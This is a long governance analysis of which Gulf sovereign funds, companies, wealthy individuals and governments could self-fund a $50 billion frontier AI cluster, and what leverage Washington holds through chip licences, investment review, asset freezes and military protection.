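State funds in Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), manage roughly $1.7 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Mubadala assets hit $385b as UAE sovereign funds boost global clout*. That is 34 times the cost of the reference cluster. Abu Dhabi could therefore finance a cluster, as Chinese state banks financed Yamal LNG. Saudi Arabia and Qatar also have sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) worth many times the price of a cluster. But all three countries buy their best chips from American companies and rely partly on American forces for their defence.

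### What the funds could spend

| Fund | Assets | Easiest part to turn into cash | Invested, January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | $385 billion | About $77 billion in public markets | $26.2 billion, including MGX |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi, AI only) | $49 billion raised for its first fund | Not published | Included in Mubadala's figure |
| Public Investment Fund, PIF (Saudi Arabia) | $905 billion | About $36 billion in treasury holdings | $14 billion |
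| Qatar Investment Authority, QIA | $500 billion to $600 billion, by outside estimates | Not published | $10.3 billion |

The spending figures come from the research firm Global SWF, as reported in Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026). They cover every kind of investment, and technology accounted for only about 30% of the regional total.

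Mubadala would struggle to raise $50 billion quickly. Asia Asset Management's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala’s assets grow 17% in 2025* (2026) puts 42% of its assets in private equity and 17% in property and infrastructure, which take time to sell. It held about $10.5 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Quartr's *Mubadala (MUBADALA) investor relations material*. The fund also pays for most new investments by selling old ones. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets, proceeds and deployments in 2025* reports that it invested $39 billion and took in $38 billion that year. Mubadala could still pay for a cluster over a year or two by selling shares, if it had access to the markets where they trade.

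PIF keeps 76% of its assets in Saudi Arabia, in holdings such as a mining company, a bank and a new airline, according to The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026). Its treasury holdings would cover one purchase of the chips and servers, but not the whole cluster. It also depends on outside lenders, and raised $34.4 billion of international debt in 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *عائد صندوق الاستثمارات العامة السعودي يتراجع إلى 120 مليار دولار في 2025*. In August 2026 a consortium led by PIF completed the $55 billion purchase of the American games company Electronic Arts. That is more than the reference cluster would cost, but the buyers had arranged to borrow about $20 billion of it from JPMorgan.

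Of the three countries, Qatar has committed the least to AI through its sovereign fund. The fund's AI subsidiary, Qai, announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian asset manager Brookfield in December 2025, and the fund has also invested in Anthropic. Global SWF thinks Qatar's budget deficit, which had reached $5.8 billion by June 2026, could lead the government to draw on the fund for the first time.

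MGX has the most money set aside for AI. Abu Dhabi set it up in 2024, with Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 as partners. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX and controls G42, so he has a large say in both the investments and the security terms that Washington attaches to them. MGX co-led fundraising rounds of $30 billion for Anthropic and $122 billion for OpenAI in early 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. Those totals include all investors, and MGX itself plans to spend only about $10 billion a year. Its first fund also includes money from North American and European investors, who could object if it paid for an ungoverned cluster.

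### Announcements and deliveries

The largest figures are political promises. In May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington spoke of $1.4 trillion committed to the United States over ten years, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That averages $140 billion a year. Global SWF expects all sovereign investors in the Middle East and North Africa to invest $136 billion in 2026, and less than half of what they have invested so far this year went to the United States. The Emirati promise may include purchases by companies, but the funds alone are investing far less in the United States than $140 billion a year.

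PIF owns Humain, which is meant to make Saudi Arabia a center for AI computing. Humain aims for 1.7 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. Its latest agreement with Nvidia, from October 2026, covers 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The reference cluster has about 11 times as many chips. Humain was due to start deploying the first 6,000 by the end of 2026. The other 21,000 depend on final agreements, and most of them are for an unnamed American customer.

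TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes some of Humain's capacity as already in use in Saudi Arabia, with chips from the American designers Nvidia and AMD.

Humain wants outside money even though its owner is a $905 billion fund. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain's chief executive wants to rely less on shareholder funding and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a data center fund. Humain plans to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract lenders, as a neocloud would. Its first foreign anchor customer, Nebius, has signed only a preliminary agreement, for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027.

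### Stargate UAE

The largest Gulf project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster. Zanon (2026) estimates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

| Role | Company | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Lead developer | G42 | UAE |
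| Builder of the data centers | Khazna, owned by G42, with MGX as an investor | UAE |
| Financier | Mainly G42 and its partners; no public breakdown | Mostly UAE |
| Chip supplier | Nvidia | United States |
| Operators | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Main tenant | OpenAI, with capacity for Emirati users | United States |

The Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. That would pay for only the chips and servers of the reference cluster, so the figure may leave out equipment that tenants supply. Khazna can borrow locally. EnterpriseAM reports that two Abu Dhabi banks backed a ten-year, $2.6 billion loan to the company in 2025, less than a tenth of the announced cost.

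An Emirati company controls the building, but two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, decide which jobs run on the cluster, and Nvidia needs a US licence to supply more chips. However, the UAE controls the land, the power supply and the police, so it could seize the chips already delivered if it broke with Washington.

By August 2026 Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Khazna was due to hand them over by the end of the year. The first chips had reached the UAE by May.

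### Aligned Data Centers

MGX's largest data center purchase gives it much less physical control. In October 2025 it joined two American-led investment groups in agreeing to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). The groups were BlackRock's Global Infrastructure Partners and the AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose members include BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and MGX itself. The price included Aligned's debt, so the buyers needed less than $40 billion of their own money, and they did not announce MGX's share.

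Aligned is based in Texas, and its campuses are in the United States and Latin America. It leases space and power to other companies, which usually bring their own chips. The buyers said its American management would stay. A stake in Aligned would therefore give MGX income and some influence over where the company builds, but little power over what its tenants train. The stake would also be one more Emirati asset that Washington could threaten.

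### Chip licences and the G42 test

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to most of the Middle East. At the time, G42 used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials had been pressing it to choose between the United States and China, and in December its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board, under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

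Washington got this result within about six months, without penalising G42. By contrast, when the United States attached conditions to the sale of F-35s in 2021, partly because of concerns about Huawei equipment in Emirati telephone networks, the UAE suspended the talks. The UAE apparently cared more about AI chips than fighter jets, or found it easier to change one company's suppliers than to rebuild its national networks.

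The G42 case is an easy test of Washington's leverage, because G42 could replace the equipment it gave up with something better and also got Microsoft's money. A state that gave up an ungoverned cluster might lose the thing it wanted. Outsiders also have to rely largely on G42 and Microsoft to know how completely G42 removed the equipment.

Since then the United States has loosened its licensing. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a planned rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries. That November it let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance would fill about 12% of the reference cluster. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain expects to need 400,000 chips over four years.

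The conditions mostly concern China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers, according to The Straits Times. The November 2026 controls on remote access are also aimed at China. None of these conditions would stop G42 from training a dangerous model of its own, though a reporting requirement might reveal the training. Washington could add a condition on training to the next licence without asking Congress.

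Stopping new licences would immediately block chips that haven't shipped, but it would affect installed chips only slowly, because they could run for years. At the reference cluster's price of $100,000 per chip with its server, refusing Humain's 400,000 chips would cost American suppliers about $40 billion in sales. They could sell the chips elsewhere during a shortage, but that would be harder in the glut of November 2026.

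### Investment review and American assets

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. A full review normally takes up to 90 days, after which the president has 15 days to decide. CFIUS can also undo a deal it never approved. In 2023, according to press reports, it made a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain, an American AI chip startup, more than a year after the fund invested.

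CFIUS could block a Gulf fund from buying into an American AI company, but it has no power over a cluster the fund pays for in another country. It could still use the fund's pending American deals to bargain over that cluster. This would also hurt American companies, which would lose an investor or wait longer for the money.

Freezing assets would be much faster and more severe. A president can block a fund's property in the United States within a day by emergency order. According to Asia Asset Management, 44% of Mubadala's assets, or about $169 billion, are in North America, probably mostly in the United States. That is more than three times the cost of the reference cluster. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority may be even more exposed, because AGSI's *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* finds that virtually none of its $1.1 trillion is invested at home.

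Freezing a Gulf fund's assets would also do a lot of damage in the United States. Under the Treasury's 50% rule, the freeze would extend to any company at least half owned by blocked funds. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) owns most of Electronic Arts, so blocking PIF would also block an American employer with thousands of staff unless the Treasury issued an exemption. Other governments would wonder whether their own investments were safe. The United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but only after Russia had invaded Ukraine. A president would more plausibly sanction only the company that built the cluster, which would hurt the fund less.

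### Currencies fixed to the dollar

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each fix their currency to the dollar. The UAE's central bank, for example, keeps the dirham at about 3.67 to the dollar and must have enough dollars to meet demand at that price. The United States could undermine this exchange rate by freezing the central bank's dollar reserves or cutting Emirati banks off from dollar clearing.

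A freeze on reserves would take effect the same day, and people might rush to exchange dirhams before the peg broke. Restrictions on a few banks would probably build pressure over weeks. Either would be a disproportionate response to one data center unless Washington saw the cluster as a grave threat. Either could also raise oil prices and would give Gulf exporters a reason to sell more oil in yuan. The pegs therefore make an extreme threat more frightening, but they don't give Washington a milder one to use first.

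### Military protection in 2026

War broke out with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE then began to revise its plans. Four of them expected the project to be spread over several sites and said officials were considering putting some halls underground. Two people said the first phase would go ahead with better protection against air attack. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Underground halls would also be harder for outsiders to inspect with the infrared imaging that Ansari describes.

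A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, and the Saudi government postponed its main investment conference to 2027. Humain signed its larger agreement with Nvidia less than two weeks after the attack.

The Iran war has strained Gulf budgets more than it has slowed the funds. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut oil revenue, but Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026) reports that the five largest Gulf spenders invested almost $26 billion from March to May, faster than their usual pace, and that only QIA slowed down. Mubadala's cash rose slightly in the first half of the year, although its net cash from operations fell to $300 million from about $2.3 billion a year earlier. A long war could still force governments to spend the funds' money at home, and AGSI considers PIF a likely source of money for infrastructure and defence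 projects.

These attacks make American air defence more valuable, so a threat to remove it would frighten a Gulf government more than it would have in 2025. But the threat is difficult to carry out. Moving a few missile batteries takes weeks, but giving up a large base could take months or years, would weaken the United States against Iran, and would expose data centers full of American companies' equipment. And since Iran targeted these countries partly because they host American forces, their rulers may wonder how much safety the bases provide.

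### What the Gulf can withhold

American AI companies want Gulf capital. Gulf investors reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's $85 billion stock market listing (LaRivee and Petit, 2026, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*). If a president punished the funds, some of the country's most powerful executives would complain.

This dependence is smaller than it may seem, though. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, NDTV reports. State investors from the Middle East and North Africa put about $30 billion, or 7% of that sum, into technology of all kinds over nine months. Losing the money would hurt most when other investors were nervous, as they were by late 2026.

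The Gulf also offers cheap power and land, while American sites wait years for a grid connection. If Abu Dhabi turned against OpenAI and Oracle, they would lose a one-gigawatt site and need time to replace it. Washington has been encouraging more business with the Gulf. In July 2026 the US Export-Import Bank signed an agreement with PIF worth up to $15 billion to help PIF's companies buy American goods. Lending to a customer gives Washington an interest in keeping the relationship friendly.

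Threatening to buy Chinese chips is the Gulf's weakest threat for now, because Huawei can't make enough even for buyers in China. The chips would become a real alternative if Huawei's output grew several times over, since China would then have a reason to supply a Gulf cluster. Gulf funds already have ties to China. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* reports that the country received 17% of their investments in the first half of 2026.

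### Could a Gulf state pay for an ungoverned cluster?

Abu Dhabi could pay for a frontier AI cluster from its own wealth. Saudi Arabia and Qatar probably could too, though either might have to sell assets or put off other projects. None would need project lenders or commercial insurers. Each government could also treat a cluster on its own territory as a state asset and decide how much supervision it needed.

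Getting the chips would be the difficult part. The quickest way for a Gulf government to obtain an ungoverned cluster at home would be to take over one that American companies had already filled. At the density of Humain's first Blackwell order, Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would hold about 80,000 chips. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, they would perform

80,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 operations,

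about 70 times the EU AI Act's threshold. The government would have to run the site without OpenAI's and Oracle's engineers, and should expect no more American chips. For a single training run, that might be enough. Licensing chips in small batches limits what a host could seize, and the allowances of 35,000 did this. The full gigawatt would not.

A fund could at first hide its spending more easily if the cluster were in another country, such as a small island state, because it could invest through other companies. But the builder would need chips from the same suppliers, and officials reviewing a licence application for 300,000 of them would ask who was paying. If Washington traced the money to Abu Dhabi, it could stop chips for every Emirati project and threaten $169 billion of Mubadala's assets, more than three times the cluster's $50 billion cost.

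A Gulf government has little reason to take that risk while it can get nearly as much computing power with Washington's approval. It might reconsider if the licences stopped, if American protection failed in the war, or if Chinese chips became plentiful. Washington's leverage also depends on its priorities. So far it has used the licences mainly to keep chips away from China and bring investment to the United States, and a Gulf state that met both demands could train largely whatever models it liked.

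## Who could pay for a cluster without outside capital

A Gulf government could buy a cluster without a bank's help, but it holds so much wealth abroad that the US government could punish it severely for doing so. A few companies, individuals and other governments may also have enough money, and some of them are much less vulnerable to US punishment.

### The self-funding test

An actor can self-fund the reference cluster if it has enough cash, or assets it could sell within two years, to buy and run the cluster without lenders, new shareholders or insurers. The cluster costs $50 billion to buy. Four years of electricity would add about $5 billion, spare chips and servers $3 billion, and staff and repairs $2 billion, bringing the total to $60 billion. An actor that wanted only a single training run would need little more than the $50 billion purchase price. An actor without insurance must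 also be able to bear the loss if the site burns down.

Published wealth figures usually overstate what an owner could spend. BlackRock manages more than $13 trillion, but nearly all of it belongs to clients. Net worth includes assets that could take years to sell. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) puts Nvidia's stakes in other companies at $109.7 billion in late October. About $65.5 billion of that, mainly shares in private companies, has no public market, so only the other $44.2 billion clearly counts towards the test.

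### Company cash flows

A company's revenue is an even worse guide, because most of it goes on running the business. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and capital spending, and these companies' capital spending now goes mostly on AI. The table gives figures for the latest quarter in billions of dollars. The last column shows how long each company takes to spend as much on its existing projects as the reference cluster costs.

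| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Months to spend $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.9 | −33.5 | 2 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 3 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 4 |
| SpaceX | 19.6 | Almost certainly negative | 8 |
| Nvidia | About 4.5 | 43.8 | 33 |

Only Microsoft and Nvidia had clearly positive free cash flow. At $18.6 billion a quarter, Microsoft would need about eight months to save $50 billion if it paid no dividends. Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports that Microsoft spent nearly $5 billion less than planned after some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. Without those delays, its free cash flow would have been lower.

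Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, adds Oracle to the four hyperscalers and finds that the five companies spent $14 billion more on capital projects than their businesses generated in cash in the first nine months of 2026. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Platformonomics finds a surplus of $62.4 billion for the four without Oracle, but its figure covers twelve months, including the stronger end of 2025. Amazon (2026) reports a shortfall of $42.4 billion for itself over those twelve months.

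The hyperscalers would therefore struggle to add a $50 billion cluster to their existing plans without raising money. In the third quarter, Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt, and Alphabet raised $29 billion of debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares. But each could pay for a cluster by giving up something else. Amazon, for example, would have to cancel only two months' worth of other projects.

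Contracts make such a switch harder. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and similar obligations. It couldn't simply cancel those orders to free up cash, though it could send some of the chips to a different site if export rules allowed. Growing cash flow may not help for years, since S&P Global Ratings expects the five companies and SpaceX to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

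Nvidia passes the test most easily. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Nvidia (Q3 Results)* gives Nvidia's free cash flow for the quarter to late October as $43.8 billion. The previous two quarters brought in $69.9 billion, so the nine-month total is almost $114 billion, nearly enough for two clusters and their running costs. Nvidia would also pay less for the hardware than anyone else. Its gross margin is about 75%, so chips it sells for $20 billion cost it about $5 billion to supply. If $20 billion of the reference cluster's hardware price went to Nvidia, the cluster would cost Nvidia about $35 billion in cash, though during a shortage it would also lose the sale of those chips to customers.

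Nvidia's surplus could shrink quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion, with $69 billion due by late January. Nvidia expects to cover them from sales, but it would still owe the money if customers stopped buying.

SpaceX is a doubtful case. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, $5 billion less than the company's capital spending. SpaceX still made a profit of $4.4 billion, because profit is calculated using depreciation instead of the cash spent on equipment. The roughly $85 billion it raised from its stock market listing in June would have paid for a cluster when it arrived, but at the current rate the company would spend that much on equipment in just over a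 year. SpaceX is used to going without insurance, but to fund a separate cluster it would have to put off other AI projects.

### Why companies with cash still borrow

Nvidia borrowed $24.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, but it would have ended the quarter with about $32 billion in cash and debt securities even without the loan. It spent $25.8 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the same quarter, according to its published accounts, so the borrowed money in effect went to shareholders.

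Borrowing like this can cost very little. If a company borrows at 5.5%, as Meta did, and keeps its own cash in ten-year US government bonds, which yielded 5.1% in mid-November, it loses 0.4 percentage points a year, or about $100 million on $25 billion. In return, it has cash ready for an acquisition or a downturn. Companies can usually deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits. They may also want to finance a long-lived building with long-term debt.

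A company's debts are therefore poor evidence that it needs lenders. If bond buyers had refused to lend Nvidia $24.9 billion, it could have skipped one quarter's dividends and share purchases instead. If lenders refused a neocloud, it could not buy its chips.

### Turning a founder's shares into cash

Forbes counted 15 people with fortunes of at least $100 billion in 2025. Most of that wealth is in shares of companies they founded or run, and few could raise $60 billion without selling a large part of those shares.

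Elon Musk has come closest. He sold about $39 billion of Tesla shares between November 2021 and December 2022, partly to buy Twitter, now X, for $44 billion. Tesla's share price fell 65% in 2022, although rising interest rates hurt most technology shares that year. Even Musk used outside money for the purchase, including about $13 billion of debt.

A founder with 800 million Nvidia shares, about 3.3% of the company, would have had a stake worth $195 billion at the October 2026 record of $243.37 a share. By 17 November, five days after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive, the price was $155.46, according to *NVIDIA-Aktie*, and the stake would have been worth $124 billion. The founder would have lost $70 billion on paper within weeks, more than the whole cost of buying and running the cluster.

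American tax takes a large share of any sale. The top federal rate on long-term gains is 23.8%, including a surcharge on investment income. California adds up to 13.3%, while Texas has no income tax. A founder usually paid almost nothing for the shares, so nearly the whole price is taxable gain. If the founder needs to keep N dollars after tax at a rate of t, and sells at an average price of p, the number of shares to sell is:

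shares = N / ((1 − t) × p)

The sales would also push the price down. If the founder got 10% less than the price at the start on average, raising $60 billion would take:

| Home state | Starting from the October record | Starting from the 17 November price |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 359 million shares (45% of the stake) | 563 million shares (70%) |
| California | 436 million shares (54%) | 682 million shares (85%) |

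The founder could easily sell the shares within two years. If investors trade 150 million Nvidia shares a day, a seller who kept to 5% of that could sell 682 million in about 91 trading days, a little over four months. Securities law would not slow the founder much. It limits how many shares insiders may sell in three months, but the limit is at least 1% of the company's shares, or about 240 million for Nvidia.

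The founder couldn't sell most of their stake quietly, however. Directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 10% of an American listed company must report each sale within two business days, so investors would notice and journalists would ask what the money was for. A founder who had left the company and owned less than 10% would usually have less to report, though the buyers' brokers and the tax authorities would still know about the sales.

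An owner whose company has just listed may have to wait to sell shares, because banks that arrange a listing usually make insiders promise not to sell for some months. Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Jumps On Blowout Quarter As AI Sends Revenue, EBITDA Soaring* (2026), a blog post, reports that such a promise expired for 1.3 billion SpaceX shares in October. At the price of about $154 given in ABC Color's *SpaceX perdió 1.084 millones de dólares en los nueve primeros meses* (2026), those shares were worth $200 billion. An insider who wanted to raise $60 billion at that point could find many others selling too.

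Borrowing against the shares would avoid the tax. But it would again require a lender, and lenders are cautious about shares in a single company. In 2022 Musk arranged a $12.5 billion loan for the Twitter purchase, secured by $62.5 billion of Tesla shares, but later dropped the loan. At the same ratio of one to five, the Nvidia founder could have borrowed $39 billion at the October record and only $25 billion on 17 November. Some companies also limit such loans. Tesla's policy has capped Musk's borrowing against his shares at $3.5 billion.

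Perhaps a few people could therefore fund the reference cluster alone, but they would have to spend most of the wealth they had built over a lifetime on chips that might be useful for only four years.

### Governments

The US government spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the reference cluster would cost less than three days of its spending. The government borrows heavily, but Treasury bond investors don't approve or reject individual projects. That power belongs to Congress, and a president might find it harder to get its approval than to raise the money.

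China had more than $3.3 trillion of foreign reserves at the end of 2025. It needs most of them to support its currency and pay for imports, but a $50 billion cluster would equal only 1.5% of the total. China could also pay for land, construction, power and Chinese-made chips in yuan without drawing on its reserves. Huawei's limited chip output would constrain the project more than the cost would.

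Russia is a borderline case. The liquid part of its National Wealth Fund was worth about 4.1 trillion roubles (roughly $50 billion) at the start of 2026, less than the country's 2025 budget deficit. The government could sell gold or make state banks lend, as it did for Yamal LNG, but the cluster would compete directly with the war in Ukraine for that money.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the country's oil and gas income, held more than $2 trillion at the end of 2025. About 70% of it was in listed shares, so it could raise $60 billion far faster than Mubadala. Norway's fiscal rule lets the government spend around 3% of the fund each year, which is about the cost of the cluster, but the government already spends most of that on ordinary public services. The fund's mandate also wouldn't let it buy chips and run them, and parliament would have to change the rules in public.

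South Korea is a good test of whether a middle power could pay for the reference cluster. It has a yearly budget of roughly $500 billion and about $430 billion in foreign reserves. In its 2025 trade deal with Washington, it promised to invest $200 billion in cash in the United States, but negotiated a limit of $20 billion a year because larger withdrawals of dollars could destabilise its currency. If $20 billion a year is about what it can safely send abroad, two years of payments would cover the cluster's $30 billion of chips and servers, but only if Seoul postponed the American investments. It could pay for most of the rest in won, and two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the memory that AI chips need. South Korea could therefore probably pay for the cluster, but postponing the investments would cause a dispute with the United States, its main ally.

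### What each would have to lose

A government that can't stop a payment may still be able to punish the payer afterwards, so the table compares each actor's ability to pay with what it would expose to a hostile state.

| Actor | Could it self-fund? | What a hostile state could seize, fine or block |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Yes, by cutting other projects | In the United States, almost everything; elsewhere, local data centers and sales |
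| Nvidia | Yes, from free cash flow | American export licences; chip production in Taiwan |
| SpaceX | Only by delaying other AI projects | American launch and radio licences; government contracts; foreign ground stations |
| Richest individuals | A few, by selling most of their shares | Shares, bank accounts and homes; freedom to travel |
| United States | Yes | Little money; chip imports from Taiwan |
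| China | Yes | Foreign reserves; exports; imported chipmaking machines |
| Russia | Barely | Oil sales and Chinese supplies; about $300 billion of reserves is already frozen |
| Norway's fund | It has the money, but not the legal power | Nearly all of it, since the fund invests only abroad |
| South Korea | Probably | Export markets; access to dollars; American military protection |

The table gives some support to the idea that those who can pay are also those with the most to lose. This is partly because people with large fortunes like to keep them where courts protect property and assets are easy to sell. Much of the world's wealth is therefore in the United States and Europe, where governments can freeze it.

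Norway is the extreme example. If it saw a 3% chance of losing its whole $2 trillion fund over an ungoverned cluster, the expected loss would be $60 billion, as much as the cluster itself would cost. Norway has also shown no sign of wanting one. The people and governments with the most to lose may, for other reasons, already be the least likely to build one, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of losing their assets deters them.

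A company's exposure to a government limits it only if that government objects to the cluster. An American company has nearly everything to lose in a dispute with the US government, but far less in one with the EU. Alphabet paid $5.2 billion for an EU fine in the third quarter, about a tenth of the reference cluster's cost, and kept building data centers. The AI Act allows larger fines, of up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. At Amazon's sales of $201.9 billion a quarter, that would be about $24 billion. A company might risk such a fine if it expected the cluster to earn much more. If the United States tolerated the cluster, no other government could easily stop an American hyperscaler from paying for it.

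An individual's exposure also falls as the project goes on. The Californian founder in the example starts with $124 billion of American shares that Washington could freeze. After selling 682 million shares, the founder would have about 118 million left, worth $18 billion at the same price. Most of the fortune would by then have gone to tax and a cluster in another country. A threat to freeze the founder's shares would therefore work best before the sale, when the government might not yet know what the money was for.

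Governments can prepare in the same way. Russia moved part of its reserves into gold and yuan before 2022, which kept that part out of the Western freeze. The West has also used up much of its leverage, because it can't freeze the same money again. Its remaining leverage is mostly the threat of further sanctions on Russia's oil trade and foreign suppliers, which sanctions have so far disrupted but not stopped.

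States that refuse outside supervision are the main exception to the claim. The United States and China can both pay for many clusters, and no foreign government can seize enough from either to make a $50 billion cluster seem expensive. Each could badly hurt the other through trade, but would also hurt itself, and a trade war is a blunt way to stop one data center. Their companies also design AI chips, whereas Russia and South Korea would both need frontier chips from abroad. Pressure on banks would not bring an American or Chinese government cluster under international rules, so those two governments would have to agree to the rules themselves.

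### When a smaller budget is enough

So far the test has applied to a cluster at the frontier. Someone who wants only the capability that a $50 billion cluster can produce today could wait for that capability to become cheaper. Its cost falls as chips deliver more computing per dollar and better training methods achieve the same results with fewer operations.

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Chips have improved more slowly, giving very roughly 35% more computing per dollar each year. If methods improve by a factor of m a year and chips by a factor of h, the time until a budget B buys what $50 billion buys today is:

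years = log($50 billion / B) / log(m × h)

A halving every eight months makes m about 2.8. With h at 1.35, the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3.8 a year.

| How fast training methods improve | Yearly fall in price | Years until $5 billion is enough | Years until $500 million is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed halves every 5 months | 7.1 times | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Every 8 months | 3.8 times | 1.7 | 3.4 |
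| Every 14 months | 2.4 times | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| No improvement; chips alone get cheaper | 1.35 times | 7.7 | 15.3 |

On the central estimate, a buyer with $5 billion could match today's reference cluster by late 2028, and one with $500 million could do so by the spring of 2030. Training for 300 days instead of 100 would take only a third as many chips, which would bring these dates forward by about ten months at the central rate of progress.

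These dates are probably too early for an isolated builder. Companies increasingly keep their best methods secret, so the builder would have to rediscover or steal them. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in very large training runs, so someone with a small cluster would gain less from it. And if governments halted frontier research, as Barnett and Scher propose, methods would probably improve more slowly for everyone. If such a halt stopped all progress in methods but left chips improving, it would delay the date when $5 billion is enough by about six years, which is the most it could achieve (last row of the table).

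Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the builder could also start from one of those and train it further. Or it could train a model on the answers of a better one, which costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Meanwhile, the frontier is getting more expensive. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling every seven months while chips improve at 35% a year, its cost will rise about 2.4 times a year. By the time today's reference cluster could be matched for $5 billion, a cluster as advanced for its time would cost about $225 billion, slightly more than Amazon, the biggest spender among the hyperscalers, plans to invest in 2026. By the time it could be matched for $500 million, a cluster as advanced for its time would cost about $1 trillion. Platformonomics forecasts that the four hyperscalers together will spend that much in 2027, so a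 single site is unlikely to cost that much by 2030, and the trend will probably slow first.

The number of people who could self-fund a frontier cluster should therefore shrink, while the number who could reach any fixed level grows. Probably no individual could pay $225 billion after tax, and most governments could not either. Tether's excess reserves would cover $5 billion, and many governments and several hundred individuals could also pay that from savings, at least on paper. Most of the roughly 3,000 billionaires on Forbes's 2025 list might be able to pay $500 million.

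Which of these numbers matters depends on why an ungoverned model would be dangerous. If the main danger is that it is better than everyone else's, a builder who reaches today's level in 2028 would be far behind and perhaps not much of a threat. But if some fixed level of ability is enough to help make a biological weapon or to escape human control, a model that reaches that level is dangerous even if it is behind the frontier, and the high price of a cluster gives governments only a few years to prepare.

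A smaller purchase is also easier to hide. If chips and servers remain three-fifths of the total cost, a $5 billion cluster needs $3 billion worth, close to the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. A $500 million cluster needs $300 million worth, less than twice the amount prosecutors attributed to Hao Global in Texas.
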